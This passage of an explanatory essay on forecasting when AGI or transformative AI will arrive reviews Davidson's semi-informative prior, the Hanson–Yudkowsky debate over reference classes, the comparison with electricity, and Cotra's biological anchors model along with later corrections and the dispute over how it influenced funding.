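To produce the combined estimate, Davidson spreads his initial confidence over several versions of the rule (this spread is called a hyperprior) and then uses Bayes' rule to shift it toward the versions that fit the record best. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to f = 1/10 and f = 1/100. The chance of 64 straight failures is 12% if f is 1/10 and 61% if it is 1/100. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5 in favour of 1/100, which raises the weight on that value from 50% to 83% and lowers the weight on 1/10 to 17%.

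The same method can allow for the chance that AGI is impossible. Suppose the person in 1956 put that chance at 20%. If f is 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raise it to 23%, and allowing for it lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. If f is 1/10, the failures raise it to 67%, because AGI would probably have arrived already if it were both possible and that easy. The forecast then falls from 18% to 5.9%. If f is Laplace's 1/2, the person would now be about 94% sure that AGI is impossible and would give it only about a 1% chance of arriving by 2036, so beyond a certain point a higher f lowers the forecast.

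A further extension treats AGI as requiring a set of separate achievements, such as human-level vision, planning and social skill. Davidson gives each its own prior and multiplies the chances together. He makes each achievement easier, so that AGI as a whole still has a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years. The chance is then close to zero in the 1950s, as it should be, and overtakes the simpler model's after 25 to 50 years. With yearly trials, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred.

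Extra requirements raise the forecast, odd as that seems, partly because the total probability for the first century is fixed, so taking some away from the early decades leaves more for the later ones. The person in isolation also doesn't know how many parts are finished, and only one may be left. If they learned that three independent parts were still missing in 2020, their forecast would be far lower. Even if each part had Laplace's generous 20% chance of arriving by 2036, the chance of getting all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8%.

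### A date that keeps moving away

Under this prior, every year without AGI lowers the chance of AGI in the next year. With yearly trials, f = 1/300 and v = 1, the person in isolation would have said in 1956 that there was an even chance of AGI within 299 years, by 2255. After n failures the median wait is 299 + n years, so each year without AGI makes the wait a year longer and moves the median date two years later. The median date was 2383 at the end of 2020 and will be 2395 at the end of 2026.

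The probability of AGI by a fixed date also falls as time passes without it, because fewer years remain. Davidson calculated in 2021 that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. 2025 ended without AGI, so his inputs imply slightly less than 4.6% today.

The chance of building AGI in a given year can rise only if growth in research or computation speeds up. Steady growth produces the same number of trials each year, and each trial is less likely to succeed than the last.

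### Is AI research really a series of trials?

The simple model assumes that each year brings a new attempt at AGI with the same chance of success. Davidson agrees that this is false, since researchers build on earlier work and AGI was less likely in 1957 than in 2020, but he thinks the assumption does little harm. Anyone who considers the early years hopeless can start the count later. He also simulated a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about 50 years its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's. He concludes that the results depend much more on his choice of inputs than on the model's mathematical form.

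One of the academics who reviewed his work objected that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, the calculation has to change after each one, and that a government hostile to AI research could change it again. The reviewer also wanted a range of probabilities with a degree of confidence attached to each, and would not have bet money on the conclusions.

Davidson's reply works only for someone who can't tell how many steps remain, like the person in isolation. The models agree only because none of them includes information about which steps are complete, and the example of the three missing parts shows how much that information can matter.

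The method is also too coarse to distinguish between similar milestones. Judgments such as "ambitious but feasible" apply equally well to AGI and to something slightly easier, so the forecast for both would probably be the same 8%. (It is not so coarse that it makes everything look likely. Asked about the philosopher's stone, Davidson would use a much lower f, an earlier start and a higher chance that the thing is impossible.)

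A more serious limitation is that the method ignores all visible progress in AI. Davidson did this on purpose, and offers the result as a starting point to adjust using other evidence. He accepts that such a prior is of little use when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. One of the main disputes about detailed models of AI is whether anyone can measure progress toward AGI that way.

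In 2021 he expected the evidence he had left out to lower the forecast for the next few years, because AI systems were nowhere near able to run a company or do scientific research. That evidence now strongly supports raising the forecast. But the amount of evidence a person needs to reach even odds of AGI by 2036 still depends on their starting probability. Someone who starts at 4.6% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 21, and someone who starts at 1% needs a ratio of 99.

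## Which reference class is the right one?

The starting probability depends mostly on which past cases a forecaster compares AGI with. Davidson's comparisons alone could support a chance of AGI in the first year of trying anywhere from about 1/3000 to 1/50, and others have proposed reference classes that he didn't use.

Any event belongs to many classes. An insurer estimating a customer's chance of dying this year could group him with men of his age, smokers or marathon runners, and each group has a different death rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The insurer can largely solve it by checking which grouping best predicted past deaths. Nobody can run that check for AGI, so people must argue for their choice of class. The longest such argument, between Hanson and Yudkowsky, began in 2008.

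### Hanson's four jumps

Hanson had been interested in the question for some time. Hanson, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list message of 2005, asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture how an innovation will come about, when they could look at how long similar innovations took. In June 2008 he offered an outside view of his own in a blog post, *Outside View of the Singularity*. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

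1. Outside views usually give better forecasts. People who have been told this still rely too much on inside views, which let them show off what they know.
2. Growth has suddenly sped up perhaps four times, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry.
3. Going by the timing of those jumps, another may already be due, and would be well overdue in a century. It would leave the economy doubling every week to month.
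4. People will insist that the next jump is an exception, as they did about dotcom companies, and we should be wary of their reasons.

The fourth step annoyed Yudkowsky most, because it makes any detailed argument about AI suspect before anyone has heard it. He replied with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must likewise come from death, and our souls must survive. Yudkowsky has Plato defend this argument against a critic who says dying is a different process from falling asleep. Plato accuses the critic of taking the inside view, like a software manager who says his project is special. The critic asks why a life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight. Plato can only answer that the resemblance to sleep is self-evident.

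Yudkowsky returned to the first step in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), which examines the experiments behind it. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who didn't expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they usually did. This year's shopping is a lot like last year's, so Yudkowsky compares these forecasts to drawing another ball from the same barrel. The experiments provide very little evidence on whether four jumps spread over 600 million years can predict a fifth.

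His argument is stronger on this point. The evidence for outside views comes from tasks that people repeat, such as homework, so it doesn't show that Hanson's series is reliable, though the series may still be informative.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky also complained that anyone can propose a different reference class, which he called "reference class tennis". A user of the forum LessWrong had put the singularity in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, and claimed that no such belief had ever come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would pick deep changes in how design happens.

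| Proposed class | Cases in it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jumps in growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | Another jump, probably within about a century |
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Many religious and political prophecies | It won't happen |
| Deep changes in how design happens | The origin of life, the start of human design | Past trends will badly understate the change, and there is no date |
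| Surges of excitement about AI | Earlier AI booms | This boom will also end without human-level AI |

Even what happens might not settle which reference class was right. If one AI rapidly improves itself and takes over, people will compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will compare that to the invention of farming, and if nothing happens, they will compare the forecasts to failed prophecies.

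Hanson has also used the class in the last row. According to AI Impacts, he thought that the current AI boom looked no different from earlier ones on an outside view, and that AI was probably at least a century away. This doesn't necessarily contradict his forecast of a growth jump, because computer emulations of human brains could also cause one. In 2008 he guessed that emulations would arrive before hand-written AI, perhaps within two to six decades. So even a reliable series of growth jumps wouldn't give a date for AI without a further argument about what causes the next one.

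### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky still needed an alternative to the outside view, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008) debated at length in *Friendliness Factors* and the blog posts that followed it. He divided forecasting problems into three kinds. When engineers know exactly how each part behaves, they can calculate the result in advance, as with the path of the first moon rocket. When there are many similar cases and planners tend to be optimistic, as with writing textbooks, the outside view works better. When the event is new and its underlying causes have changed, he thought both methods fail, leaving only a "weak inside view", in which the forecaster thinks through the causes and accepts only rough conclusions that the arguments overwhelmingly favour.

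His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against anyone who extended the trend to 2015. But human engineers produce that trend. He argued that if minds that think a million times faster took over the engineering, progress should speed up, however long the old rate had lasted. He would not say by how much, or when such minds would arrive.

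Commenters criticized Yudkowsky for not giving a date. One pointed out that a prediction without a date can never fail. Another said that someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has to act as though it is coming either soon or late. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't produce numbers he didn't have. That is a fair answer, but it means that someone who uses his argument to dismiss Hanson's "within a century" can't then use it to support "within a decade".

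In *Parsing The Parable* (2008), Hanson replied that he had never claimed outside views always win, and that inside and outside views are usually about equally valuable. He also denied that uncertainty favours the inside view. When people understand a process poorly, they disagree about which causes to put in a model and what values to give them, as well as about which past cases resemble it.

He later objected to the contrast between "surface" resemblances and "deep" causes. Every comparison leaves out most features, and a good one keeps those that matter for its purpose. A hammer's weight matters to someone who has to carry it, and its colour matters to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. Economists had tested their ways of comparing innovations on many cases, while Yudkowsky was relying on ideas about "optimization" that he had mostly worked out himself and that few others had tested.

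Yudkowsky replied that grouping brains, farming, industry and AI under one word already assumes most of the conclusion. He also thought that understanding causes could let us predict events that have no precedent. For example, we might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people, or because we know what its poison does to nerves and muscles. The second prediction would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock, but it depends on a lot of well-tested chemistry, and nobody in 2008 had anything comparable for self-improving AI. Yudkowsky later tried to make the idea more exact, and identified the key issue as how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself further.

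Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their tone suggests. Hanson saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series would not continue roughly as before, so he did not trust the outside view blindly. In 2010 he protested that he had never tried to shut down the discussion, and Yudkowsky granted that he usually hadn't, apart from the June 2008 post. They also agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. Their largest disagreement was over whether a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. The choice of reference class therefore had much less effect on their timelines than on what they expected to happen.

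### Too many things called "outside view"

By 2021, people were using the term "outside view" for much more than comparisons with lists of past cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk and later a founder of the AI Futures Project, proposed that people stop using it. He had heard someone say that we must take the outside view of an AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, since an outside view would work far better if we had seen many takeoffs.

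He listed the things he had heard people call an outside view. Besides counting similar cases, they included drawing loose analogies, extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, distrusting claims that sound like science fiction, and stating an intuitive prior. Cotra's biological anchors model, which uses the cost of brain-scale computation to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, was on both this list and his list of things people call an inside view. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

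Kokotajlo liked most of these methods, but he objected that people were crediting them with evidence from studies that had tested reference classes. For example, someone who thinks that AI enthusiasts are biased toward early dates might move their own date ten years later. The research on planning supports correcting for bias by using the record of similar cases, but this person has chosen the ten years by intuition and has probably not looked for biases that point the other way. Kokotajlo wanted people to name the method they were using, so that others could ask how good it is.

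Several readers defended the term "outside view". One reviewer said that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", which is no reason to give those words up, and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved his own judgments. He would have preferred the milder advice of asking people what they mean by the term. Kokotajlo called that sensible but stood by his stronger advice. Another reviewer saw a real difference between the two lists, because people use the outside methods to look for patterns and the inside methods to look for mechanisms. This reviewer found the labels useful for keeping track of what an argument is meant to do, as long as nobody assumes that one kind is better.

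Another defender noted that reference class tennis should also be a problem in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, where people predict political events. Forecasters there have plenty of classes to choose from and still do well. This defender admitted that the problem might be much worse for other kinds of question. AGI seems a likely case, since AGI forecasters, unlike those in tournaments, don't find out fairly soon whether they chose a bad class.

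The same person gave a good example of a class that does help, which is past claims that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect. Some people argued that AI reached this level at about the time computers matched the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive soon after computers match the human brain. But Bostrom had written in 1998 that AI reached roughly insect level in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar claim in a book around 1990. Clever people have compared very different machines to insects, which is a reason to distrust the comparison. The class contains actual cases, though none are arrivals of AGI, and it tests only one step of the argument.

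### Who has to prove what?

Distrust of strange claims is the hardest item on Kokotajlo's list to dismiss. If a stranger hands you a flyer about a secret cancer cure made of entangled particles, you can reject it without knowing any physics, because such flyers are almost always wrong. Many people react to forecasts of transformative AI the same way and say that such a wild claim needs extraordinary evidence.

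Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but argues that transformative AI within a few decades is less extraordinary than it sounds. To judge that, we need to estimate how improbable the claim was before seeing the evidence, and that estimate depends on which reference class we choose.

One possible reference class is centuries. The *"Most Important Century" series*, to which Karnofsky's essay belongs, argues that this century could be the most important ever for humanity. About 120 centuries have passed since farming began. If each were equally likely to be the most important, this one would have a chance of less than 1%, and raising that to even odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 119. Counting future centuries would make the chance smaller still.

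Other reference classes give the claim a much higher prior. Davidson's record of research efforts gives AGI a 20% chance by 2100, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 is enough for even odds. Roodman's growth curve puts the median date for explosive growth at 2043, and anyone who accepts it would need evidence to *doubt* a transformation this century. The "burden of proof" is a prior that depends on the reference class.

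The class of centuries also fits the question poorly. As one reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out, AI could bring a revolution as large as the industrial one without making this the most important century, because several more revolutions of that size might follow. A low prior that this is the most important century therefore doesn't imply a low prior for transformative AI.

A *very* low prior is also hard to justify when the right class is in doubt. Suppose someone is 90% sure that forecasts of explosive growth belong with failed prophecies, and would give such growth no chance if that were so. They put the other 10% on Roodman's curve, which gives about a 90% chance of explosive growth by 2065. Their overall probability is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. To get below 1%, they would have to be about 99% sure that the prophecies are the right comparison. For the same reason, someone who gives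 real weight to the prophecies can't be nearly certain of explosive growth by 2065.

### The comparison with electricity

People today also often propose the class of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which change most of the economy but take decades to do it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor relied on this class in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished inventing AI methods from building products and spreading those products through the economy, and argued that the later stages have their own speed limits.

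Their main example is electricity, for which they draw on the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took roughly another 20 years for that share to reach half. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings, new training and a lot of trial and error.

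The two have since updated the argument with Rishi Bommasani. They now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. But they still expect changes in people and organizations to determine how quickly AI has its effects.

The comparison with electricity is better than most, because it includes a cause for the delay that we can look for with AI. Hospitals and law firms also have to retrain staff and reorganize work around AI, and regulators still need time. The comparison is less useful for predicting dates, because it doesn't show which event in the history of AI corresponds to the opening of Edison's power station. If the delay is 40 years, the effects should arrive in the 1990s counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956,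 or in the 2060s counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

The electricity comparison could also break down as AI improves. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, but an AI as good as the best managers and engineers could do much of that work, though it would still have to wait for buildings, laws and public trust. So the comparison depends partly on whether AI becomes good at reorganizing a business, which is a messy, open-ended task. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If the gap lasts, people will have to do the reorganizing and the comparison should hold up fairly well. If it closes, one of the main causes of the delays in electrification will be much weaker for AI.

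This reference class applies to only some of the milestones. It suggests later dates for transformative AI and explosive growth, which depend on the wider economy. It is much less relevant to the Superhuman AI Researcher, because an AI company can adopt its own models without waiting for hospitals or factories. Someone could fully accept the comparison with electricity and still expect that milestone in 2027.

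*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attacks the comparison in another way, suggesting that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Hanson said that people prefer inside views because they like showing off. Neither remark helps anyone decide which past cases AI resembles.

### How to test a proposed class

No reference class for AGI has a record close to that of railway projects, but some are much worse than others. A few questions help to sort them.

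- **Did the earlier cases predict the later ones?** Yudkowsky's rule is that the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. A very mixed class passes too easily, since almost anything resembles farming as much as farming resembles the first animal brains. It helps to hide the latest case and try to predict it from the others. When Hanson did this with growth data up to 1900, his preferred fit put the middle of the industrial transition 40 years too late.
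- **Is the cause still there?** A trend that depends on human engineers is a decent guide for as long as humans do the engineering.
- **Who decided what counts as a case?** People stop calling a belief a prophecy once it comes true, so a class of prophecies will contain mostly failures. Davidson's list of scientific achievements has the opposite fault.
- **Does the class concern the right milestone?** Records of how technologies spread can't date an invention.
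- **What happens if you swap it for another reasonable class?** If the answer moves from 1% to 50%, the forecaster should spread some probability over both and admit that the choice is doing most of the work.

It can also help to split the event into parts and find a reference class for each. A software architect who commented on Hanson's post said that his firm estimates a large job by splitting it until each piece resembles something the firm has done before. When a piece resembles nothing the firm has done, the most experienced people guess and add a large margin, such as doubling the time. Forecasters can do something similar with AI, because the price of computation and the growth of spending on it both have long records, even though AGI has none.

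## What do detailed models of AI progress add to base rates?

Detailed models try to account for what people can observe about AI itself, most of which base rates leave out. The most influential of these models is biological anchors, which Ajeya Cotra completed in 2020 as a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy. It treats computing power as the main bottleneck and estimates when somebody will be able to afford enough of it to train transformative AI. Cotra's forecast was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

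### From a brain to a date

Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains the calculation. The human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second. If one firing is roughly equivalent to one floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of computer arithmetic, the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The report behind this figure, by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith, gives a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain, so it would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

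Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. The difference depends partly on how long the AI must wait to find out whether it did well, which is seconds when playing a slot machine and years when starting a company. Cotra estimated the training computation for three such waiting times, based on how past neural networks had scaled. She also made three estimates based more directly on biology.

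| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Everything animal brains computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

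The weights add up to 90%, leaving a 10% chance that none of the six anchors is right. For comparison, training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. The evolution anchor multiplies 10²⁰ animals by 10⁵ FLOP per second and 10¹⁶ seconds. It treats every animal as a nematode worm, because worms are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the world's annual output. Cotra expected three trends to make the training affordable. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached about 1% of a country's GDP.

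A simplified calculation shows how these trends produce a date. It assumes that the computation needed and its price both halve every two and a half years from 2020. By 2040 each has halved eight times, so the cost of the 10³³ run has fallen by a factor of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, to $150 billion. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches about $180 billion by 2040, so somebody can first afford the run around then. Cotra's median was later because she limited how far algorithms could improve and gave some weight to much larger requirements.

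### Which inputs had data behind them?

Cotra based all three trends on data and then adjusted them. The price of computation had recently been halving every three to four years, but she expected new chips to bring back an older, faster trend. She extended the recent trend in spending to 2025 and chose a slower rate after that.

Her figure for algorithms came mainly from the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, which found that the computation needed had halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time of two to three years, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but can't yet do so for transformative AI. She warned that, of her four main inputs, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

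The amount of computation needed was mostly a judgment. Cotra compared engineered systems with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. *Open Thread 422* (2026), a post on Alexander's blog, reports an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these examples have little to do with machine learning and so would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. This is a weakness because the estimate was meant to reflect how good AI algorithms were in 2020.

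In 2022, Alexander tested how much the inputs mattered by changing several at once. He gave more weight to the childhood anchor and assumed faster algorithmic progress, but slower hardware progress, economic growth and growth in spending. The median moved from 2052 to 2065, which he considered a small change. But the faster algorithmic progress partly offset the delay from slower hardware progress and spending, so the test doesn't show how much each input could matter alone.

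### What went wrong

Four years later, Alexander concluded that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. His review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), nevertheless defends most of the model. More computation did drive AI progress after 2020, and Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. Her largest error was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they improved by about 200% a year.

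These figures came from Epoch AI's data, which John Crox had used in 2025 to check Davidson's later version of the model. That version allowed for AI speeding up AI research and gave a median of 2043. "Effective" computation, which counts both the amount of computation and how efficiently algorithms use it, had grown 10.7-fold a year, while the models had projected 3.6-fold. With the measured growth rates, Davidson's version gives 2030.

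The simplified calculation above gives a similar result. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress, to threefold a year, moves the date from 2040 to 2030. If Cotra had not lengthened the study's 16-month halving time, the date would have been about 2036. Her adjustment therefore accounts for roughly four of the ten years, and the study's own estimate for most of the rest. According to Alexander, later research found that efficiency can improve ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. The earlier study had measured an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the big savings.

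Some earlier critics had come close to spotting this. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, though he mainly suspected Moore's law and mentioned algorithms only in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates. A range of rates would have put more probability on early dates.

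A published rebuttal to Alexander argues that he was too kind. He had said that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The rebuttal compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of aliens arriving with new technology. Even if the two cancelled out, a government would still question the rest of the forecast. The number of computations done by prehistoric worms has no obvious bearing on how to train an AI, and the rebuttal argues that including it suggests the whole method was detached from reality.

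The rebuttal also argues that much recent progress came from letting models reason for longer before they answer, which Cotra's model didn't include. Yudkowsky had warned in 2021 that a change of method would make such calculations useless. Alexander doubts that this change was large enough to do that, given that the model spans about twelve orders of magnitude. One reader of the rebuttal agreed, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

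The corrected date of 2030 is also weaker support for the model than it looks. It matches what many forecasters believed in early 2026, but those beliefs could be wrong. And Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined as software that would raise world growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, pointed out in December 2025 that 2050 was still a reasonable median by this definition, though his own was about 2045.

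### Does the model replace a prior or hide one?

Barnett was replying to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), which set off long arguments on two forums. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought best and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people don't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo replied that, as he remembered it, the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe, and said that he uses models to refine his intuitions as well as to correct them.

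A reader of Alexander's review similarly suspected that if Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to change something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander answered that Cotra had found only one suitable study, so she had little room to choose. The reader replied that when Cotra moved her date earlier in 2022, she listed about five reasons, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. This shows that a reasonable person could have got an earlier date from the same model, though it doesn't show what motivated Cotra in 2020.

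The model's spread of probability over how much computation AI will need is a prior. It covers 17 orders of magnitude and rests on weights that nobody can derive from data. But the model turns a guess about a date into a guess about computation, and connects that guess to trends people can check. By 2025, Crox could identify the input that was most wrong and calculate how much it mattered, which would have been impossible if Cotra had just guessed 2052.

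The trends were also useful on their own. One participant in the thread noted that Cotra had predicted a billion-dollar training run by 2025, while in 2022 a group of skilled general forecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. Yudkowsky's complaint is much stronger against the anchors and their weights, which people still can't check.

### How far should a weak argument move someone?

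One of Cotra's defenders in the thread called biological anchors "the worst form of timelines prediction", except for all the others. He also thought its central argument was somewhat crazy in an absolute sense. Another participant asked whether it could be right to change your mind a lot because of such an argument, even if it was the best available.

The participant who asked thought it usually wasn't. A good argument for a particular date is more likely to exist if that date is correct, but people can invent crazy arguments for any date. The likelihood ratio for a crazy argument is therefore close to 1, so the argument should have little effect even on someone with no settled view. The model may be the clearest account anyone has of how AI could arrive and still be very unlikely to be true.

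The defender replied that when you know almost nothing, the first piece of information can teach you the most. By "crazy," he said, he meant that the argument was poorly supported and hard to reconcile with how brains and computers work. He gave it a "medium" chance of being a good general framework. Doing nothing until better arguments appear is also a decision that carries risks.

A standard formula for combining a prior with a noisy measurement helps to separate the two positions. If both are bell curves, the weight on the measurement is

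(spread of prior)² / ((spread of prior)² + (error of measurement)²)

Suppose someone's guess about the computation needed has a spread of six orders of magnitude, and a model's estimate has a typical error of three. The weight on the model should then be 36/(36 + 9), or 80%, even though its estimate is typically wrong by a factor of a thousand. If the typical error is twelve orders of magnitude, the weight falls to 20%. An estimate unrelated to the truth should get no weight, however little the person knew beforehand. A vague prior is therefore a good reason to give weight to a noisy argument but not to an irrelevant one, and the two participants mostly disagreed about whether biological anchors was noisy or irrelevant.

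### Did the 2050 median steer funding?

Yudkowsky had started the thread to check a belief about Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk. He thought it had been wrong to expect AGI in about 30 years and to put the chance of AI ruin below 10%, and that these beliefs had determined its funding. He remembered its staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the views that would determine whether his institute got money. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

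Some evidence supported his account of the beliefs. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had said, with some caveats, that he found Cotra's forecast the most informative. A researcher who had worked at a group it funded agreed in the thread that a 30-year median and a 10% risk fairly summarized its views around 2020. But he didn't think these numbers had much effect on grants for technical research. People who fund such work tend to plan for early arrival anyway, because they think they have more influence if AI comes soon.

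Karnofsky replied similarly. He had thought a 10–50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action, and between 2016 and 2022 he had spent time working out what the organization should do if transformative AI was ten, five or three years away. He added that people can make good decisions with mediocre forecasts, as a trader can decide whether to buy a stock without working out the full range of its future prices.

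Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will go down within the week, while someone else is trying to get people into the lifeboats. He also thought that researchers learn what a funder wants to hear, and that funding work on early AI "just in case" produces papers that do more harm than good.

His claim about effective altruists in Oxford held up less well. In the EA Forum discussion, the philosopher Toby Ord reported that he had asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their timelines in 2017. Their eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle one was 2034. That is good evidence of what people in Oxford believed, but little evidence about who controlled the money. The participants mostly offered recollections about funding, and nobody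 could show which grants Open Philanthropy would have made if Cotra's median had been 2035. Her report did give a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, so a funder could have relied on it completely and still planned for early AI.

### How people combine the methods

In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed the main forecasts of the time and asked its staff how much they trusted each model.

| Model | Kind | Median | Average weight |
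|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside view | 2052 | 50% |
| Semi-informative prior | Outside view | After 2100 | 28% |
| Jumps in growth, based on Hanson | Outside view | After 2100 | 16% |
| Counting major insights in AI | Outside view | After 3000 | 3% |
| Simulating a human brain | Inside view | 2064 | 3% |

The outside-view models gave later dates because they assigned a lot of probability to arrival centuries from now, in case AI needs unforeseen breakthroughs. Forecasts based on overall judgment gave earlier dates than most of the models. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, had a median of 2043. Its forecast had recently moved earlier, largely because its members had shifted from outside to inside views.

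Epoch AI's weighted average of the models had a median of 2089, compared with 2045 for its average of the judgment-based forecasts. Its staff also disagreed about how to weight the models. One gave biological anchors 83% and the semi-informative prior 8%, while another gave them 42% and 50%.

The results also depend on the method of averaging. Suppose one model gives transformative AI a 50% chance by some date and another gives it 1%. The ordinary average is 25.5%. Epoch AI averaged its judgment-based forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds. In this example the odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 99, so their geometric mean is about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* combined expert surveys, biological anchors and the semi-informative prior in several ways, two of which gave an 8% and a 19% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

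Kokotajlo thought that people shouldn't average biological anchors with other models. In a comment quoted in the LessWrong thread, he compared it to a climate model, which people improve by correcting its inputs and adding what it leaves out. This works well for a specific disagreement, such as the view that data will run short before computation does. It is harder to do for the worry that AI needs something nobody has thought of, although a forecaster can represent that worry crudely by putting more weight on very large requirements.

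Another forecaster, who spent about 40 hours on the question, published all of his weights. He put 20% on his inside view and 80% on his outside view, and added a few years to the timelines from his inside view and half of his outside view to correct for bias. This gave a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and about 20% by 2050.

His version of Cotra's model directly determined less than 3% of his forecast. He gave the inside view a weight of 20%. Within it, he gave a 43% chance that AGI would transform the world at all, and then a 30% chance that neural networks would basically be enough to build it. He used the model only in that case, so its share of the forecast was 0.2 × 0.43 × 0.3. The 43% surprised readers, as it was far lower than most people in his community would have said. His outside view, which had the other 80% of the weight, included Davidson's prior but also expert surveys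 and the opinions of individual forecasters, so a large part of that 80% was deference to other people.

Cotra finds general outside-view advice hard to use because two common pieces of it conflict. One is to be very uncertain about the future, which means spreading probability over more years, including the next few. The other is that predictions of something extraordinary happening soon have usually been wrong, which means putting less probability on the next few years. A bell-curve forecast centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years gives AI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030. Doubling the standard deviation to follow the first piece of advice raises that chance to 16%, which goes against the second.

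Someone suggested that Cotra could follow both by widening her forecast mostly toward later dates. She thought that was fair, and said she often makes her forecasts wider than feels reasonable to her. But she spends most of her time looking for mistakes in the inside view, because finding them is more likely to help her decide which way to move the forecast.

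## How should a forecaster's median move on learning about AI?

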